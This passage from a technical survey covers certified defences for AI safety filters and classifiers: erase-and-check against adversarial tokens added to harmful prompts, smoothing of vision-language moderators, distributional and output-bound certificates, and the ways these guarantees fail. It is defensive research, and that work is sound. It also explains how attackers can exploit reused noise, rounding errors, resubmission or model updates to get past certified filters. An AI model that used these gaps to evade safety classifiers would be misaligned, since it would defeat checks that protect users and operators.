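The certified accuracy is therefore the classifier's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has altered, and it can be measured without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Llama 2, an open language model instructed to act as a classifier, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT, a small text model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 test prompts. Its training and validation data also came from AdvBench, so its score may not carry over to other kinds of harmful request. A classifier that flags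 everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the useful figure is the share of safe prompts that still get through. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, this was 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

The price rises steeply when attackers can add tokens elsewhere. If they may insert one block anywhere, the defence has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens. If they may scatter tokens through the prompt, it has to try every subset of up to d tokens. The number of checks, by the length of the prompt that arrives, is:

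| Where tokens may be added | Limit d | 100-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 | 19,811 |
| Scattered | 3 | 166,751 | 167 million |
| Scattered | 6 | 1.3 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

With DistilBERT on one A100 graphics card, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, the average was 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens, 4.59 with up to four and 28.11 with up to six. The last figure is possible only if the prompts were much shorter than 100 tokens. With Llama 2, they had to stop at 12 tokens for a single block and 3 for scattered tokens.

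More checks also mean more false alarms, because one mistaken flag is enough to block a safe prompt. If a classifier wrongly flagged one version in a thousand, independently each time, 1,811 checks would block 84% of safe prompts. Real mistakes are not independent, and DistilBERT still let 98.3% of safe prompts through at the 30-token limit for a single block, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster.

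A variant of this method checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. In tests that added up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, it still caught more than 90% of the altered prompts, in under 0.03 seconds each. It has no certificate, because it may skip the shortened version that matches the original prompt.

The erase-and-check guarantee holds only if the harmful request remains in the prompt word for word. It does not cover a paraphrase, a translation or a request spread over several messages, unless the classifier also flags those. The guarantee applies to the classifier's label for the prompt, not to the language model's reply. If the classifier does not recognize a harmful request, the defence passes it to the language model, which may or may not refuse.

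### Attacks on an image and its caption together

Smoothing can use the same asymmetry by lowering the threshold for an alarm. In the masking example with 100 words and 10 kept, suppose the filter flags 95% of the copies of a harmful prompt. Under a majority vote, the certificate covers five changed words. If the system instead raises an alarm whenever the share of flagged copies exceeds a tiny threshold τ, the condition becomes p_A − Δ > τ, and the certificate covers 24 words.

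In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply such a rule to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that judges whether a picture and a text violate a written safety policy. Their threshold is 0.000046, so the smoothed filter answers "unsafe" if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 gets that label. For an attack on the image alone, the certified radius becomes

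$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹(0.000046) is about −3.9. An input labeled "unsafe" on only half of its copies therefore has a radius of 3.9σ, whereas a majority vote would give it no radius.

If an attacker has pushed the share of flagged copies down to the threshold, a sample of 10,000 copies would contain no flagged copy about 63% of the time, and finding at least one with 99.9% probability would take about 150,000 copies. The smoothed filter also labels a harmless input unsafe if the underlying filter wrongly flags more than one in 22,000 of the input's noisy copies.

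Separate certificates for the image and the text don't cover an attacker who changes both. Suppose an operator uses a majority vote, masks a 100-word text as above, adds image noise with σ = 0.5, and measures p_A = 0.95. The certified image radius is 0.82 if the text is unchanged, and the text certificate covers five changed words if the image is unchanged. If the attacker makes both changes at once, the winning class may keep only 23% of the votes.

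Applying the two theorems one after the other is sound but gives a smaller radius than necessary. In this example, the winning class has at least 53.4% of the votes after five changed words, and the Gaussian formula then gives an image radius of 0.04. Delattre and colleagues solve one worst-case problem in which the image and the text together determine how much rarer the attack makes each noisy copy. For the same five changed words, their theorem gives an image radius of 0.15.

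They tested their certificate on memes in which the image and the text are each harmless but the combination is not. They built 400 such cases from a public collection of hateful memes, and report averages over the 100 for which at least one of the methods certified something. The attacker could add tokens to the end of the text:

| Certificate | Average image radius | Average number of added tokens |
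|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both together | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

Certifying the image and text together loses little, but three tokens is a small limit. Delattre and colleagues could certify almost nothing at five or more tokens, even with the image unchanged, while the attacks Kumar and colleagues tested added up to 20. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certified number fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, the same difficulty that limited the sentiment classifier.

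A full certificate with 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Cases in which only the combination is harmful made up just 7.5% of the 1,680 samples in a broader safety benchmark. The average allowances on that benchmark were similar, at 3.62 tokens and an image radius of 3.37.

### Guarantees about an average prompt

Operators often want to know how a model behaves on a kind of prompt, rather than on the neighbours of one prompt. They can define a random procedure that generates prompts of that kind, sample from it, and count the failures. The Clopper–Pearson method, also used in smoothing, then gives an upper bound on the model's failure rate over prompts drawn from that procedure. If 10 of 1,000 sampled prompts fail, the true rate is at most 2.4%, with 99.9% confidence. The operator needs only black-box access and one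 reply per prompt, so the size of the model affects only the price of each query.

*Lumos* (2025) describes certification tasks of this sort as sampling procedures. One, which tests medical knowledge, picks a random drug from a database, then a disease the drug treats and a disease for which it is contraindicated. It asks the model which drug treats the first disease and is contraindicated for the second. The prompt includes background text on the drug and both diseases, and lists four options in random order, of which only one is correct. The certificate concerns the probability that the model correctly answers a question generated this way.

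Another task in *Lumos* concerns counterfactual bias, which is the tendency of a model to reply differently when only the group of people mentioned in a prompt changes. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) gives certificates that bound the average rate of biased replies over a distribution of prompts. A program can check a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but a person or another model has to judge whether replies are biased, so the bound is only as reliable as those judgments.

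A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on a particular prompt. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure, it adds only 0.0001% to the failure rate, but an attacker can send that prompt at will. Suppose the distribution adds 20 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 to each question. The chance of drawing one particular harmful string is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so a sample will never include it and a bound on the failure rate will not reflect it. The certificate also holds only for the distribution the operator specified. Users whose questions are longer, in another language or about rarer drugs may see a different failure rate.

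### Bounding what the model may write

A language model usually picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many replies. An operator could sample replies and use the Clopper–Pearson bound to bound the probability that a reply satisfies a constraint. With access to the token probabilities, the operator could also bound it deterministically using BEAVER, a verifier from December 2025.

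For example, suppose the constraint is that the reply must not contain a digit. The model's first token is "The" with probability 0.60, "It" with 0.25, a digit with 0.05, and something else with 0.10. Replies that start with a digit violate the constraint, so the probability of satisfying it is at most 0.95. The verifier then explores replies that begin with "The" and finds that complete replies without a digit have a total probability of 0.45, replies that have reached a digit have 0.03, and replies it has not finished exploring have 0.12. The probability that the model satisfies the constraint is therefore between 0.45 and 0.92, and further exploration can only narrow this range.

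The method needs no relaxations, because the prompt is fixed and each pass through the network gives the actual probabilities, apart from rounding. It can therefore work on any model the operator can run, including ones far too large for bound propagation. The difficulty is the number of possible replies. If each token in a 20-token reply had a probability of one half, the whole reply would have a probability of about one in a million, and 10,000 such replies would account for only 1% of the total probability. The bounds tighten quickly when the model concentrates on a few short replies or when violations appear early, and slowly for long free text.

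The result also covers only one prompt. Changing a single word changes all the probabilities, so the operator has to compute the bounds again.

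## What does a certificate on a very large model guarantee?

Suppose an operator sends 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph to a large hosted model and obtains a certificate for the answer "dog", with a radius of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.001. An attacker may still get the service to answer "cat", even if the proof is correct.

### The vote and the single answer

A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, but an ordinary service answers from a single query to the base model f. The votes on noisy copies of a photograph carry no information about f's answer on the photograph itself, because a single point has zero probability under Gaussian noise. If f answered "dog" on every noisy copy, the operator would compute the same certificate whether f answered "dog" or "cat" on the original. Cohen and colleagues describe an exception in which f is a linear classifier and g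 is identical to it, but foundation models are not linear.

The certificate also doesn't cover a service that adds noise once and returns the model's answer. By the worst-case formula for smoothing, a class with 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.5 may keep only 84% after an attack of length 0.5. The class still has a majority, so the certificate holds, but the service may answer wrongly 16% of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the image may need only about six tries on average.

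The vote also needs fresh noise. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure returns an answer other than g's with probability at most α, where the probability is over the noise the operator draws for each prediction. If the operator reuses 100 stored noise patterns to save work and an attacker learns them, the attacker can search for a change that fools f on exactly those noisy copies, and the bound no longer applies.

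A smoothed vision-language model may return a different kind of output from the original. In the moderation setup of *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, a judge labels the replies to noisy copies of the input, and the vote returns "harmful" or "harmless", while the user expects a reply. If the service sends one of the replies at random, that reply may be harmful even though the majority are not. If it sends only replies labelled harmless, the judge provides the protection, and the certificate adds only the guarantee that most noisy copies will still produce such a reply after an attack.

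A white-box verifier avoids these problems because it certifies the network that answers the user. But the proof holds only for the exact weights and operations the verifier analyzed. If a provider rounds the weights to 8 bits to save memory, users get a different network, which the original proof doesn't cover.

### How the failure probabilities add up

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. An operator who certifies all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at α = 0.001 should expect up to 50 invalid certificates and cannot tell which ones. These errors shift the reported certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in expectation, but they matter more if the operator needs every certificate to hold. If sampling errors are independent and occur at the full rate that α allows, a set of 1,000 certificates has a 63% chance of containing at least one invalid certificate.

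The operator can fix this by lowering α. The chance that any of N certificates fails is at most N times α, so setting α to 0.001/N keeps the chance for the whole set at 0.001. If all copies agree, the number of copies needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For σ = 0.5:

| Certificates that must all hold | α for each | Copies needed for a radius of 1.0 | Largest radius with 100,000 copies |
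|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 301 | 1.91 |
| 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 771 | 1.79 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 901 | 1.77 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹² | 1,201 | 1.73 |

Each certificate in a set of a billion needs four times as many copies as a single certificate. When the votes are split and there are many copies, lowering α shrinks the radius even less. If 90% of 100,000 copies agree, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ reduces the radius from 0.632 to 0.626. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

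The bound assumes that the operator runs the procedure once per input. At α = 0.001, an operator who runs it ten times on a difficult image and keeps the largest radius raises the failure probability to as much as 1%. An attacker who does not know the noise cannot steer the procedure towards a failure, so submitting 1,000 altered images at the same α yields at most one false certificate on average.

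### A radius spread over 150,528 values

Cullen and colleagues give a rule for converting a certificate from one norm to another. If an input has d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every change in which no value moves by more than r/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.0013 per value, or 0.33 of a brightness level. An 8-bit file cannot record such a small step, so the ℓ∞ ball that the certificate covers contains no 8-bit image except the original. The ℓ2 ball does contain others, such as images that differ from the original by one level in up to 16,256 of the 150,528 values.

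Researchers often test image classifiers against ℓ∞ changes of a few levels per pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 6.1 to cover changes of up to four levels in every value (ε = 4/255). Smoothing can certify a radius of at most 3.81σ when 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, so the noise level σ would have to be at least 1.6. Even with a diffusion model as denoiser, the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues already misclassified two in five ImageNet images at σ = 1.0.

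Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other balls. Results from 2020 leave little room for this in the case of ℓ∞. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise distribution that certifies an ℓp ball of radius ε, with p above 2, for every possible base classifier. They proved that for 99% of the pixels, the noise η must satisfy

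$$\mathbb{E}\,\eta_i^2=\Omega\!\left(d^{\,1-2/p}\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}\right),$$

where δ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes and Ω means "at least a constant times". For ℓ∞, the typical noise on each value therefore has to grow in proportion to ε√d. For ε = 4/255 and a 224 by 224 colour image, ε√d is again 6.1.

A short argument gives the same growth rate. An attacker can move each of the d values by ε, up or down according to a fixed choice of signs. A base classifier could multiply each value by its sign and add the results, and the attack would raise this total by εd. Smoothing can certify this classifier only if the noise hides the shift, so the noise must itself change the total by at least order εd. Averaged over all choices of signs, the square of the noise's contribution equals the sum of the squared noise values, because the cross terms cancel.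 This sum must therefore be at least of order ε²d², so each value needs a noise variance of at least order ε²d.

Correlated noise does not solve this problem. If the operator adds the same random number to every value, the noise hides an attack that brightens the whole image. But a classifier that adds up the values with alternating signs, in a checkerboard pattern, cancels this noise completely and can detect a checkerboard attack.

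*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise drawn independently for each value. Gaussian noise gives essentially the best dependence on d, even for p above 2. Yang and colleagues proved a related limit in the same year for methods that use only the labels of noisy copies. These results limit what anyone can prove from the votes alone, but they don't show that smoothed classifiers are fragile under ℓ∞ attacks. A proof from the votes alone has to allow for classifiers like the one that adds up signed values, which a verifier that reads the weights can rule out.

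Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the upper bound on the ℓ2 radius also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. They split the image into two smaller images with m and n values and smooth each separately, which changes the rate to 1/√m + 1/√n. With equal halves, this is about 2.8 times 1/√d, so the gain is a constant factor and the bound still shrinks as images grow.

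The formula for the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not contain the input dimension d, so the radius can shrink as d grows only if the model can handle less noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. For example, repeating each pixel of a 56 by 56 photograph in a 4 by 4 block enlarges it to 224 by 224. A classifier can average each block, which cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. It therefore handles σ = 1.0 on the large image as well as σ = 0.25 on the small one, and its certified radius is four times as large. But changing every value by one level also produces a change with four times the L2 norm in the large image, so the guarantee per pixel value stays the same.

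In this example, the noise that Blum and colleagues require also grows fourfold, and the enlarged image can tolerate exactly that increase. Their conclusion that the noise eventually swamps the image therefore depends on the extra pixels adding little redundancy. In real photographs, the extra pixels are probably partly redundant, because neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical. The argument of Cohen and colleagues explains why higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee, as long as the operator raises σ with the resolution, but it does not make a guarantee of 4/255 achievable.

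### Rounding errors

The theorems behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit the difference to find violations inside a certified radius. This can happen with a linear classifier, whose radius is the lead of the top class divided by the length of the weight vector. If the lead is 2 and the length is 3, the true radius is 0.6666…, but a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds it to 0.667. An attack of length 0.6668 can then flip the answer inside the certified radius.

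Interval arithmetic fixes this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which gives a radius of 0.666. The paper demonstrates the fix for linear models and exact certification, and leaves other verifiers to future work. It also covers attacks on smoothing, but does not relate their success rate to the failure probability α, so some of the successful attacks may be failures that α already allows.

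Ordinary computers keep about 7 or 16 significant digits, so each rounding error is tiny, but a verifier performs an enormous number of operations on a large network. Many published certificates do not account for the accumulated error. For example, *Vertex-Softmax* proves its bounds for exact arithmetic but computes its tables in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It also describes a version of its softmax solver that rounds outward, and its numerical check of 361 score boxes found no violations.

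Vertex-CROWN, the verifier built on this solver, certified 70 of 500 Fashion-MNIST images at ε = 0.02, each with a margin of at least 0.0001. Rounding error could therefore have produced a false certificate only if it exceeded 0.0001. This is reassuring for a network with a single transformer block, though the paper does not present it as a proof for the whole network. In a deep network, the bounds grow from layer to layer, and rounding errors can grow with them.

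These gaps weaken *LipNeXt*'s objection that smoothing is unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. Without a rounding analysis, a deterministic certificate also has some chance of being wrong, and nobody has calculated that chance. The operator of a smoothed model can at least set the failure probability α to 10⁻¹².

Smoothing has its own rounding problem, which α does not cover. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voracek and Hein, 2022) builds a simple classifier that exploits floating-point arithmetic to obtain false certificates. Rounding can reveal the original input, as in a toy example where an image has ten pixels, all equal to 0.5, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the computer keeps three significant digits. Every noisy pixel is then a whole multiple of 0.001. For instance, 0.5 + 0.0123 becomes 0.512. If all the pixels are 0 instead, a noise value of 0.0123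 stays 0.0123, which is not a multiple of 0.001.

Now suppose the classifier answers "A" if all ten noisy pixels are multiples of 0.001, and "B" otherwise. At the first image, it answers "A" on every noisy copy, and 100,000 copies give a certified radius of 1.91. The all-zero image is inside that radius, only 1.58 away, but there "A" gets about 21% of the votes and "B" wins. This could not happen with exact Gaussian noise, because a noisy pixel would almost never be a multiple of 0.001.

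Rounding every noisy pixel to two decimals before classification removes nearly all of this information, and a service that accepts only 8-bit images rounds in a similar way. A strict proof must still account for what remains. Voracek and Hein give a sound smoothing procedure for floating-point arithmetic and compare its certificates with the old ones. A trained network is unlikely to use the last digits of its input as the toy classifier does, but a certificate is supposed to hold for any classifier f.

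Cullen and colleagues point out that differential privacy researchers, whose field smoothing came from, also had to deal with rounding errors. That field now has OpenDP, an open library whose developers check both code and proofs. Cullen and colleagues suggest a similar project for certificates.

### Certified, but wrong or already attacked

Cullen and colleagues' main criticism would apply even with perfect arithmetic. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, but it does not show whether the input is clean. Suppose a smoothed classifier labels a clean photograph "cat" with a radius of 0.5. An attacker moves the photograph a distance of 0.9, where the classifier answers "dog" with a radius of 0.3. The operator sees only the altered photograph and gets a valid certificate for "dog". Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate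 gives the operator reliable information to act on.

The best reply is that the distance between two inputs is the same in both directions. If the attacker can move an input by at most 0.2 and the altered input has a certified radius of 0.3, the clean original lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier gives both the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the attack did not cause the error. Cullen and colleagues accept that the class cannot change when the attacker stays within the certified ball. In the cat example, the certificate misleads only an operator who assumed that nobody could move a photograph by as much as 0.9.

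Certificates also force such attacks to change the input more. Two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap, so the attacker had to move the photograph by at least 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. An operator can require a larger change by rejecting every answer whose radius is below a threshold, but this also rejects clean inputs with small radii. Some Lipschitz classifiers, including GloRo, build in a similar rule by abstaining in a band between the classes.

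The reply is sound only if the attacker's limit is smaller than the certified radius, and for large images it often is not. An attacker has no reason to keep a change small if nobody looks at the image. Even an invisible change can move an image far from the original. If shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes its values by 0.05, the shifted copy is at a distance of about 19 from the original, far outside any radius that smoothing has certified on ImageNet. Cullen and colleagues make the same point about rotations and translations.

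Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use a published radius to avoid searching where no attack will succeed, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This helps only if attackers cannot compute the radius themselves, as they can for a model with public weights. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other defences, which they call "security theater". They acknowledge the view that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think complacency is the likelier result. They support this prediction with argument, not with data on operators.

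### When the provider changes the model

Voracek and Hein mention a function that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 on every later call. With 100,100 calls per certificate, smoothing would certify the answer 0 for nine inputs in a row, and all nine certificates would be false after the millionth call.

If a provider replaces a hosted model during the count, the votes measure an average of two models. Suppose the old version answers "dog" on every noisy copy of the image and the new one on 40% of them. A change halfway through gives "dog" 70% of the votes and a certified radius of about 0.26 at σ = 0.5, although the new version gives another answer on most copies. Replacing the model after the count voids the certificate, as does changing the image resizing or the instructions that the provider adds to each request.

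The operator has to certify every input again after each update. At the illustrative prices used earlier, about a third of a cent per query, certifying 50,000 inputs at a radius of 1.0 costs about $52,000 each time if all copies agree, and about $133,000 if all the certificates must hold together with 99.9% confidence.

Incremental randomized smoothing, which reuses old certificates, can reduce the number of queries needed to recertify an updated model. It works even after the provider has withdrawn the old version, if the operator stored the noise and the answers from the original certification. Suppose 90% of 100,000 noisy copies of an input agreed at σ = 0.5, and the new version gives the same answers as the old one on 1,000 of these copies, chosen at random. The certified radius is then about 0.61, compared with 0.56 from 1,000 fresh copies alone.

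Re-sending the stored copies can also reveal an update that the provider did not announce, if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If an update changes the answer on 1% of the copies, re-sending 300 of them detects it 95% of the time. Detection is harder when the model samples its answers at random, because they vary even without an update.

Operators who hold the weights can decide when to update, and a checksum confirms which version is running. A white-box verifier must still repeat its proof for every input after each update. A Lipschitz network avoids this because it computes a new radius with every answer. The erase-and-check guarantee depends only on the safety classifier, so the operator can replace the language model without losing it. If the classifier changes, the operator must remeasure its accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts.
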